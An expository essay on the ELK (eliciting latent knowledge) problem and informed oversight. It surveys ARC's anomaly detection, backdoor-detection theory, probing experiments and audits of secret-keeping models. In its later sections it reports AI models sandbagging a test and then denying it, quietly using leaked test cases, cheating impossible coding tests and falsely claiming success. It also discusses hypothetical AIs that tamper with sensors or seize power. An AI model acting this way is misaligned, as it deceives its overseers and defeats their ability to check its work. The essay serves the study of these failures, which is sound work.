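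The SmartVault's design partly avoids this. Its predictor learns from how well it predicts the camera, and forgetting about photographs would make its predictions worse. The search for a good plan happens afterwards and doesn't change the predictor. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward signal built with ELK could either train an agent directly or guide a search over predictions, and this is a reason to prefer the search. For the essay writer, one could train a separate network to predict what a side-by-side comparison with every book in the library would show, then query that network about each draft. The network would have to keep track of sources to predict well.

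The reduction mostly works. It handles plagiarism if something other than the reward keeps the agent informed, and it handles hidden messages if the agent understands the question and the overseer thinks to ask it.

### From informed oversight to ELK

For the opposite reduction, let the task x be a situation together with a question, let the output y be an answer, and let U be high when the answer is true. The agent can use everything the predictor has computed. A solution to informed oversight would then give an agent that answers as truthfully as it can. This allows honest mistakes, as does ELK, which requires only that the answers match what the predictor knows.

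To get a probability instead of a yes or no, U can be a score that rewards accurate probabilities, such as

U = 1 − (p − d)²

where p is the reported chance that the diamond is safe, and d is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. In the earlier example, the predictor put the chance at 3%, while a person who saw the predicted video would say 99.98%. By the predictor's own beliefs, reporting 3% earns about 0.97 on average, and reporting 99.98% earns about 0.03. An agent that maximised U would therefore be honest.

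But nobody can train on U itself, so the agent's reward is the overseer's estimate of U. If the overseer is a person who has only seen the video, the honest report gets about 0.06 and the false one almost 1, which reverses their ranking under U. Christiano's 2016 assumptions don't rule this out, but they include an overseer stronger than the agent, and any solution may rely on that. ELK does not include this assumption.

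A person with AI assistants might know enough to serve as the missing overseer. But ARC objects that gradient descent may find things out more efficiently than any process people can follow, so this overseer could need far more resources than ELK allows. A second copy of the predictor would also know enough, but the 2016 overseer has to be aligned as well as strong. To act for the vault's owner, the copy would have to reveal what it knows, and getting it to do that is the problem ELK poses.

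The remaining possibility is to proceed in small steps, as in amplification, with each truthful predictor helping to oversee a slightly stronger one. This works only while the person and the assistants together are more capable than the next predictor. It fails when a predictor suddenly acquires a new way of representing the world, which is also when the contest entries that trained a series of reporters fail.

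Even with the right overseer, a solution that made training ten times more expensive could stay within MIRI's cost limit but exceed ELK's.

### Is ELK informed oversight with a weaker overseer?

ELK is easier than the 2016 problem would be without its strong overseer. Christiano's own work suggests that the two are the same, because by 2019 he was trying to build an overseer that knew everything the agent knew. But without the strong overseer, the 2016 problem would require a weak overseer to train a strong agent to do its best by the overseer's goals, which is most of what people mean by aligning an AI. ELK requires only truthful answers, which somebody still has to turn into a reward.

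Christiano and colleagues show how much else this takes with an imaginary AI called Cakey. Its training consists of baking cakes and getting a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious they are. Once it is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everybody to rate its cakes 10 for the rest of time. To get Cakey's skills without the coup, they suggest the following steps:

1. Search for instructions that would let a person with AI help bake equally good cakes.
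2. Use a solution to ELK to connect those instructions, which may be as opaque as "run this physics simulation", to things people care about, such as whether anyone is alive.
3. Have the person score predicted futures, mainly by whether people are safe and still free to decide what they want.
4. Train a new AI on those scores.

They think much of the plan's difficulty lies in the second step. They also admit that the AI from the last step might behave well in training and then seek power once deployed, so even the whole plan wouldn't be enough. If they are right, ELK is the hardest part of informed oversight with a weak overseer, but not the whole problem.

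ELK also involves a mismatch between the model's concepts and people's, which deleting the assumption doesn't introduce. A strong agent can share its overseer's vocabulary. A chess grandmaster may know that a tempting move loses when a novice doesn't, but both think in terms of bishops and checks, so the grandmaster could explain the danger in a sentence. Conversely, an overseer might be better than a network at every task and still be unable to read the network's internal numbers. ARC's worst cases combine a weak overseer with an unfamiliar way of representing the world, while the 2016 examples, such as the plagiarist who could name the book, have neither.

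ELK is easier in another respect. An essay's value depends on taste, and U in the 2016 problem includes all of that value. ELK sets aside questions without a clear answer, so a solution wouldn't necessarily let us judge whether the essay is good. Christiano and colleagues list the complexity and incoherence of human values among the problems they don't try to solve directly.

The 2016 assumption is also harder to satisfy now. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated human experts, so we can no longer assume that the stronger overseer is a person. It would have to be a machine, or a person who relies on machines, and somebody would then have to establish that this overseer is aligned, which Christiano took for granted in his post.

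### Exchanging the counterexamples

ELK's human simulator is also a problem for the 2016 report. Suppose the overseer trains the agent to write reports, using essays where an ordinary text search has already found any copied passages. One agent names every source it used. Another predicts what the search will find, and reports copying only when it expects a match. Both get the same score in training, but afterwards the second agent reports every reworded copy as original, because it doesn't expect the search to find a match.

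The overseer's strength makes a full simulation of it harder to fit inside the agent, but this agent only needs to predict the result of the plagiarism check, and a text search is a short program. In ELK the human simulator can be small because a person's model of the world may be tiny next to the predictor. In the 2016 problem the overseer is larger than the agent. If the agent had a billion parameters and the overseer ten billion, the agent couldn't contain a full simulation of the overseer, whereas an honest report only requires it to remember which books it used. A complexity penalty, which ARC's breaker defeated by making the predictor enormous, would have a better chance here if the agent had to simulate the whole overseer.

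The overseer can respond by varying the check. If it reads 1,000 random books out of a million, as in Saunders's proposal, it catches about one copied essay in a thousand, including reworded ones, so it would find about 100 among 100,000 copied essays. An agent that had only learned to predict the text search would be wrong about many of those 100. These catches favour the honest report as long as the overseer leaves the other 99,900 essays unlabelled instead of marking them as original. ELK has no dependable equivalent, because its worst case includes tampering that no experiment can reveal afterwards.

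Encryption is the clearest example of the 2016 problem, but it causes less trouble for ELK. The overseer of the cat painter can't read a hidden message because it sees only the finished picture, whereas an ELK reporter can read the message inside the network before the agent encrypts it. If somebody else encrypted the message and the agent only passed the bits along, the agent may not know what they mean, or even that they are a message, and neither problem counts this as a failure by the agent.

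Encryption might even supply the training questions ARC was looking for, which are hard for a human simulator and easy for the direct translator. A person operating the vault could encrypt some text and ask the reporter for the original. But the direct translator could answer only if the predictor represented the original text internally, and anything in the video that let the predictor infer the text might also reveal it to an observer.

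A technique related to encryption does more damage inside the reporter. The scrambled human simulator from ARC's contest defeats any penalty on reporters that are easy to adapt, because scrambling is easy and unscrambling is hard, as with the cat pictures. According to ARC, such a penalty doesn't show whether training has produced a scrambled simulator or a direct translator. It's unclear how readily gradient descent would find a scrambled simulator, but the penalty would favor one.

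One of ARC's ideas might also help with plagiarism. Christiano and colleagues compare their consistency checks to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions powerful provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing answer, which limits what the verifier can learn. The verifier can learn much more from two provers who can't communicate, because each has to answer without knowing what the other was asked. An overseer could similarly run two copies of the novelist, and ask one where the storm scene came from and the other why the captain has a limp. Honest copies would consult the same record of how they wrote the book, while dishonest ones would need a story that stayed consistent under every pair of questions. However, the theorem depends on carefully designed questions, and nobody has designed them for originality.

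### Where ELK came from, according to ARC

Christiano and colleagues give MIRI "significant epistemic credit" for ontology identification, and the page they cite for it already includes a diamond and a camera. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a program with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example uses diamond because the amount of it seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The difficulty is finding carbon atoms in the program's model of the world.

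The program learns to predict what its webcam will show. Its best predictor presumably represents the surroundings somehow, but people understand only its output, the webcam data. Asking for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because the program can build a helper that takes over the webcam and shows it such pictures.

Fixing the format in advance can fail if the real universe doesn't fit that format. Suppose every model the program considers is made of classical atoms, with carbon as "type 6", so that anybody can count the type-6 atoms with four type-6 neighbours. The real universe obeys quantum physics, so no such model describes it directly. The simplest model that fits the evidence would describe a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The program would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside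 that computer.

Nobody in this story evaluates the program's work. Arbital mentions that the program could ask its programmers when it was unsure, but then it would have to identify them in its model too. ELK includes a person who asks questions and scores the answers, which makes it look more like informed oversight than its acknowledged predecessor does.

Christiano and colleagues list other differences from the older work. They want good answers only in clear cases such as tampering, they study networks trained by gradient descent instead of agents that revise their physics, and they are less confident that such a network contains anything like a world model. They considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification", but chose a new name after talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI.

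They also mention "generalizable environmental goals", from MIRI's 2016 agenda. Taylor and colleagues want a system to put a sandwich in a room, not just fool the sensors into perceiving one. The system has a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. It could fool all three with an object that has the right weight and looks like a sandwich from where the camera and the person are. Like ARC five years later, Taylor and colleagues doubt that better sensors will work for very capable systems.

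Their suggestion starts from a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich, perhaps because the system watched somebody put it there. A function φ summarises any state S as a short list of numbers, and the system tries to get close to G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

A printed picture of a sandwich and a rock on the scale may give the right readings now, but moving the camera would reveal the fake. If φ has to predict future observations, it should distinguish the fake from a real sandwich. This fails if the system unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a virtual world, a "delusion box", that shows a sandwich whatever the system does next.

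Taylor and colleagues then suggest looking at the past. Just before the system enters the box, it can still back out and see that there is no sandwich, so φ should put that moment far from G. If φ can change only slowly, the box must be far from G too. Suppose the distance is 10 just before the system enters and φ can move by at most 1 per step. The distance is then at least 9 just after, but after ten steps in the box the distance could be zero, so limiting φ's speed alone may only postpone the failure. Christiano and colleagues like the intuition but couldn't turn it into a promising approach to ELK.

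The example of the sandwich, the camera and the printed picture closely resembles ELK's example of the diamond, the camera and the photograph, so Christiano and colleagues describe ELK as one possible way to solve the environmental goals problem. ELK adds a second output that helps a person judge the situation. This output resembles the report in the agenda's section on informed oversight, a section they don't mention.

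Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* poses a smaller version of the same challenge: building a machine that pursues a real object even though it could fake the object or fool its own senses. For a fuller version, it refers readers to "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", Yudkowsky's forerunner of the human simulator. According to Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky worried mostly about mistaken labels and about a predictor that already contains a model of the person who gives them. They worry more that simulating a person may be simpler than translating honestly, even if the reporter has to build its model from scratch.

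The ELK report mentions informed oversight only once, in footnote 32, which is about the obstacles to debate and amplification. The footnote belongs to the passage that assumes those methods work as well as anyone could hope. Christiano had come to think that the most severe difficulties would remain even then.

Taken literally, this means the ELK report assumes that informed oversight has been solved and that ELK is the problem that remains. That fits the 2016 version of informed oversight, since solving it would still leave the vault's owner without a strong enough overseer. It doesn't fit the 2019 version, in which the overseer has to know everything the agent knows, because such an overseer could tell the owner about the photograph.

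## What results has the newer statement led to?

ELK has led to theorems and experiments that the 2016 problem did not, but none of them shows how to get an honest answer when nobody can check it. Most of the theory comes from an idea that ARC published in 2022. The idea was to examine why the predictor predicts that the cameras will show the diamond, rather than train a reporter to answer questions about it.

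### Good predictions for unusual reasons

The idea is called mechanistic anomaly detection, and it develops the ELK report's vague hope that reasons for consistency could separate honest reporters from dishonest ones. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes roughly these steps:

1. Collect many cases where the predictor expects the cameras to show the diamond, and where the diamond really is there.
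2. Find an explanation, π, of how the predictor's parameters and these inputs produce that prediction.
3. When the predictor expects the cameras to show the diamond in a new case, test whether π still accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, treat the plan as suspect.

The second step involves a lot of explaining because a picture of a diamond is a particular arrangement of millions of pixels. The views from several cameras have to be consistent with each other, and the picture has to stay the same from one frame to the next. If the predictor simulates physics, π might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change.

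Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber studied the original and built something that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation doesn't cover this, and it wouldn't cover even a replica that was perfect down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't move them, whereas in the replica's case a huge disturbance happened to leave identical atoms behind.

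In the general version, f(x) is a number that summarises what the model predicts for an input x, such as how safe the diamond will look. The aim is to find out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

between a new input x* and the average training case comes from the causes that explain the differences among training cases. Suppose the average is 0.70 and a new plan gets 0.99. If better locks and faster alarms explain the high scores in training, and they also account for 0.27 of the extra 0.29, the plan is probably fine. If they account for only 0.02, and the rest comes from the part of the predictor that models the camera lens, somebody should look at the plan more closely.

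This avoids the translation that makes ELK hard. Nobody has to find the predictor's variable for "diamond", and there is no reporter that could turn out to be a human simulator. But the owner learns only that something is unusual. A vault that stopped a thief by a brilliant method it had never needed in training might be flagged too. An owner who rejected every flagged plan would lose much of the AI's usefulness. Wei Dai's suggestion of giving low scores to actions the overseer doesn't understand had the same problem.

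The same method could apply to the 2016 essay writer. One would explain why original essays get high marks, then flag any essay that gets a high mark for another reason, such as a passage the agent had memorised. The method doesn't require a weak overseer. But the 2016 statement discouraged this approach, because Arbital's aim was to find solutions that assumed little about the agent's internal workings, and this method needs a detailed account of them.

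The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also proposed small test cases. One uses a 100 by 100 Game of Life grid with two sensors that detect live cells. In every training case, a single glider, a pattern that moves diagonally, triggers the first sensor and then the second exactly 200 steps later. The task is to recognise cases where two separate gliders happen to trigger the sensors with the same timing. ARC expected this to be an easy instance of ELK, because simulating a human offers little advantage, but did not expect anomaly detection to solve it easily.

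### What counts as an explanation?

ARC spent much of 2022 trying to work out what π should be. A mathematical proof would work, but ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complex predictor's parameters make the diamonds in its predictions stay put. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied a weaker kind of argument that mathematicians already use informally. For example, if we know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, we treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities.

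For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime should therefore be about 1/(ln N)², which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but that estimate is badly wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. Arguments of this kind give a best guess, which a better argument, such as the one about even numbers, can overturn.

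Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example that is closer to a neural network. A small circuit computes

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)

where each input is 1 half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both brackets contain x₂. Pointing out the shared input is an explanation in ARC's sense, since it is a fact about the circuit's structure that corrects the estimate.

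Christiano and colleagues call a program that uses such arguments a heuristic estimator. Given a quantity X and arguments π₁, …, πₙ, it returns a best guess, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). They list six properties it should have. It should get constants right, its estimates should add up as averages do, and it should accept proofs. It should ignore irrelevant arguments, and the order or repetition of arguments should not affect its estimate. It should also treat two quantities as independent unless an argument connects them.

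They knew of no estimator with all six. A simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds that anybody can prove. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. This estimator gives a probability of 1/2 to each of "both are 1", "only A is 1", "only B is 1" and "neither is 1", so the four probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. Even a good estimator wouldn't improve with every argument it received, because a valid reason to raise an estimate may move it further from the truth if an equally valid reason to lower it is missing.

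The paper therefore states a problem more than it solves one. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Christiano's 2016 argument relied on a similar condition for the overseer's score, but it assumed that both sides had sensible expectations, so there was no reason to ask how a program could form such expectations about another program's inner workings.

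### What can be proved about backdoors?

ARC's cleanest test problem for anomaly detection involves backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it misbehave on a secret trigger and act normally otherwise. It gives the model two different mechanisms, and the researchers know which one produced each output. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the problem into a game:

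1. An attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an ordinary function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects one of the inputs, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces f with f*, which must give a different answer on x* but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The attacker knows the defender's method. The defender has a full description of the function and can see its outputs on typical inputs. The game is interesting only because the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker commits to f. If the attacker could see the trigger first, f could be a function with a backdoor and f* the same function without it, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

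The performance of a defender with unlimited computing time depends on the VC dimension, d, of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. A class with a higher d is more flexible, so examples reveal less about any one function in it. The defender's smallest possible chance of error grows in proportion to dε, until the defender can do no better than guess.

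The defender predicts the function's answer on the suspicious input from its answers on other inputs, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. Suppose d is 100 and the attacker may change one answer in a million. The defender looks at about 100,000 examples. The chance that any of them was altered is at most 10%, and a known prediction method has an error rate of at most 100/100,000, or 0.1%. Repeating this with fresh examples and taking a majority vote makes the 10% risk negligible, which leaves a total error well below 1%.

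Real defenders have limited time, and for them the results are less favourable.

| Functions the attacker may use | Time the defender has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any class with VC dimension d | Unlimited | Detection is almost certain if ε is much smaller than 1/d |
| Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples | Polynomial (grows manageably with the size of the problem) | Detection is possible |
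| All circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial | Detection is impossible, given certain cryptographic assumptions |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with uniformly random inputs | As long as it takes to run one tree | Detection is possible |

The impossibility result mainly assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Roughly, this means that one can scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except how it behaves. The scrambled human simulator from ARC's contest used a similar idea, but nobody had proved a theorem about it. If the assumption holds, no efficient detector can work on every finished program. One may still work on the programs that training produces, because gradient descent, unlike an attacker, does not use cryptographic tools. The result for decision trees also gives some hope, because there the defence is faster than learning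 the tree from examples.

Christiano's 2016 problem already included a toy model with a secret shortcut and cat pictures containing encrypted messages, so a cryptographer might have arrived at something like this game without ELK. Cryptographers had proved in 2022, in work that Christiano and colleagues cite, that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors when the defender never sees the trigger. But ELK and anomaly detection gave researchers a reason to study the easier case, in which the defender sees the suspicious input and only has to judge whether the model is handling it in the usual way.

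### Predicting failures too rare to observe

In 2025, ARC adopted a goal that is easier to measure. Suppose a detector C takes the output of a model M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is safe. Developers search for inputs that lead to catastrophe and train M to behave better on them. For this they need the average value of C(M(x)), which they can't get from random testing if catastrophes are rare. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

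Knowing how the system works can make the chance of catastrophe easier to estimate. If C returns 1, meaning a catastrophe, only when three independent conditions hold, and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. The Alignment Research Center points out that estimating this by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about 3 million.

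ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that understanding a network is always at least as good as testing it. For any network there should be an explanation, of about the same length as the network, that lets an estimator achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. This is the accuracy that random testing would achieve in the same time. The bound applies on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation written for one question could just state the answer.

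The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which means that it may never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Extrapolating from this sample would give an average of 1. The estimator must instead give 100/2ⁿ, unless the explanation provides a reason to expect 1 elsewhere. This rule suits a model that may behave well only while it is being tested, though it seems perverse for ordinary software.

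ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. That is a major change from ELK, where the reporter had to answer in human terms.

During 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found methods that match random testing on several mathematical problems, including estimating the average output of simple networks with random parameters. It made partial progress on two-layer networks where training has set only the second layer. ARC says it has since launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its methods for random networks. But a network with random parameters hasn't learned anything, so it has no knowledge to elicit. The results show that the approach can work in principle on some networks, but whether it works on trained ones remains open.

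The evidence from language models is weaker still. Hilton and colleagues tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small transformers with one to four layers. Modelling the network's internal activity worked better than random testing, but searching for inputs likely to produce the rare output worked better than both.

### Where anomaly detection fits now

A detector that M can fool would ruin the plan, however well ARC could estimate its average output. Alignment Research Center hopes to handle this with a second detector, A, which returns 1 when an output looks safe for an unusual reason. Training would then minimise the average of

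max{C(M(x)), A(x)}

so M would be penalised both for outputs that look catastrophic and for outputs that look safe for the wrong reason. The plan assumes that C is good enough that M could fool it only by deliberately working out how. This is closer to informed oversight than to ELK, because it scores an agent's output and corrects the score using information about how the agent arrived at it.

Anomaly detection, the idea ARC developed specifically for ELK, is now one of the least developed parts of its programme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the agenda by ARC researcher Michael Winer from June 2026, lists it as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer could not begin to say how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

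ARC has also shifted its focus from the finished network to training, because a finished network could in principle be impossible to analyse, as with the obfuscated circuits. It plans to record each piece of structure as it appears during training. The same approach was possible in the 2016 toy model, where a log of the agent's queries exposed the shortcut. Winer hopes that such a record would make it possible to build an "epistemically competitive" overseer, one that has picked up every fact the model has learned. Christiano was looking for almost the same kind of overseer in 2019.

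Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and explained the decision in *Returning to ARC*. He sees the agenda as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, which he gives a less than 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the agenda is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which would be much faster feedback than the builder-breaker game gave.

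Some outsiders doubt the foundations of ARC's research. One commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* argued that ARC had based a very ambitious plan on heuristic explanations without results to justify this. For example, ARC had no proposal for which parts of an image model to treat as independent when it recognises the texture of a cat's fur. ARC didn't claim to rebut this fully in its reply, and conceded that it had previously focused too much on one specific version of the idea.

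Another objection, raised in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that an explanation of limited size can't include everything. It would have to cover a model's plans to deceive people, even if those plans don't affect its performance, while leaving out countless other things that don't affect it either. A commenter who had since returned to ARC replied that by 2026 ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

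### Looking for truth inside language models

Other researchers went straight to experiments on language models. They couldn't rely on simply asking a model what it knows. The research group EleutherAI points out that a language model first learns to continue human text, and people often write false things, so the most likely continuation isn't always true.

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. A small program called a probe then read the model's internal activity and gave each statement a probability of being true, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no". Nobody told the probe which answers were right. It learned by minimising

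(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe strongly favors one answer. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers. The researchers had the correct answers to all of these questions but used them only to grade the probe.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many things besides truth pass this test. Suppose a probe outputs "yes" for every question that contains the word "banana" and "no" for all others. One of its two probabilities is always 1 and the other is always 0, so its loss is zero. They proved that the same is true of any feature that divides questions into two groups. When they added random words to the prompts, the method sometimes found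 those words instead of the answers, and when a prompt included a character's opinion, it could find the opinion. This is a serious problem for ELK because a person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth, so this loss can't distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. Probes trained with some labels could often find the right answer inside a model that was giving the wrong one. The models' own answers separated true statements from false ones less well when "Bob" was in the prompt, and the best probing method recovered 89% of that gap. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75%. The 75% figure matters more for ELK, which also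 has to generalize from easy training cases to hard ones. But the hard questions were only hard for these models, and people could still check the answers.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* applied ARC's idea to models of this type. Its detectors learned what a model's internal activity normally looks like, then flagged cases that differed substantially. They worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. They measured how unusual the activity was without explaining it, so the experiment tested a rough substitute for ARC's proposal.

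*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Fabien Roger and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to reproducing the vault example. It introduced four text datasets, each with several measurements of whether some event had happened. The measurements could all be positive either because the event had happened or because they had been tampered with. A detector could learn from trusted cases without tampering, and then had to tell the two apart in the remaining cases. The experimenters knew the right answers but withheld them from the detector, which put it in a position much like that of a vault owner who can't tell when the camera footage is false. The methods tested beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect. The 2016 statement probably wouldn't have led to this test, since its examples more naturally suggest a test for plagiarism.

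### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later trained three kinds of model to keep secrets. The first gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows an instruction hidden in the prompt with a simple code, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal it. The third answers as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing when asked.

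The training data for the first and third models never states the secret outright, so these models had to infer it. To check that they had, the researchers gave them tasks that require knowing the secret, and the models did about as well as ordinary models that had been told it. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various tools.

The best tools were simple. One was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. When the auditor could ask for the secret directly, these tools revealed the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They did much worse on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, though asking for it in another language helped.

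Tools that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without processing its secret, which leaves these tools little to read. An earlier draft of their paper made the tools look unrealistically good because the training data for two of the models was so narrow that it left traces of the secret throughout the models' activity. The researchers fixed this by mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations. The vault's predictor might be easier to read, since it has to work out the tampering to predict the video.

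The simple tricks probably would not work on a human simulator. The secret-keeping models learned to deny something in their usual role as an assistant, and the tricks get them out of that role. A human simulator has no such habit. If it is given the opening "The diamond is", it can finish the sentence with what a person would believe.

The auditor also had a much easier job than the vault's owner. It knew what kind of secret to look for, and it could have guessed the user's gender correctly half the time. The secrets were a word, an instruction and a fact about a person, all of which people understand. Cywiński and colleagues add that secrets may be harder to find when they emerge over a long and complicated training process than when they come from a single round of extra training.

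They also cite failures that nobody planted, which resemble informed oversight more than ELK. In one, OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional test and denied it when asked. In others, models used leaked test cases to solve coding problems and didn't mention it, like the plagiarist who keeps quiet. Researchers discovered these failures because they could compare the models' actions with their statements.

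People can check the answer in every one of these experiments, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the method had worked. Researchers can come closer to the real problem by withholding the answers from the method, as Roger and colleagues did, or by using an auditor weaker than the model. They can easily plant plagiarism or hidden messages, but they can't plant a fact that depends on concepts no person has, so this kind of experiment can't test the hardest version of ELK.

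### Research that reviewers can't check

The problem may first become serious in AI safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper from the AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of this research, and each generation helps decide whether the next is safe to use. Even if no agent tries to sabotage the work, people could end up with a convincing but wrong safety assessment.

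People's judgement is systematically flawed on some research tasks that lack clear answers. One is deciding what a test of honesty implies about how a model will behave once it has real power, which nobody can safely settle by giving the model power and waiting. As in informed oversight, training on human approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. The paper's example is an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. And if a safety argument uses ideas that people can't follow, reviewers, like the vault's owner, can't judge it for themselves.

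Reviewers also have to combine many results that may share the same flaw. Suppose ten studies all find that a model is safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is one in 10 billion. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would be misleading if it were, the chance is at least 5%. The uncertainty reported for each study could be correct and the overall assessment could still be far too confident. Neither ELK nor informed oversight covers this step, since an agent could answer every question honestly and still misjudge how its results are related.

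The paper also reports that, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can check these cases too, because anyone who knows that a task is impossible knows that a report of success is false. For tasks without such a check, the paper suggests that developers could train agents on easier tasks and predict how they will behave on harder ones, or break hard tasks into parts that people can judge.

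ARC will have to deal with this too, since *Returning to ARC* advertises for someone to automate as much of ARC's technical work as possible. People or software can verify an AI's proof that an estimator matches random testing. It is harder to check whether the estimator is "mechanistic" in the sense that matters for safety, because ARC has no formal definition of the word.
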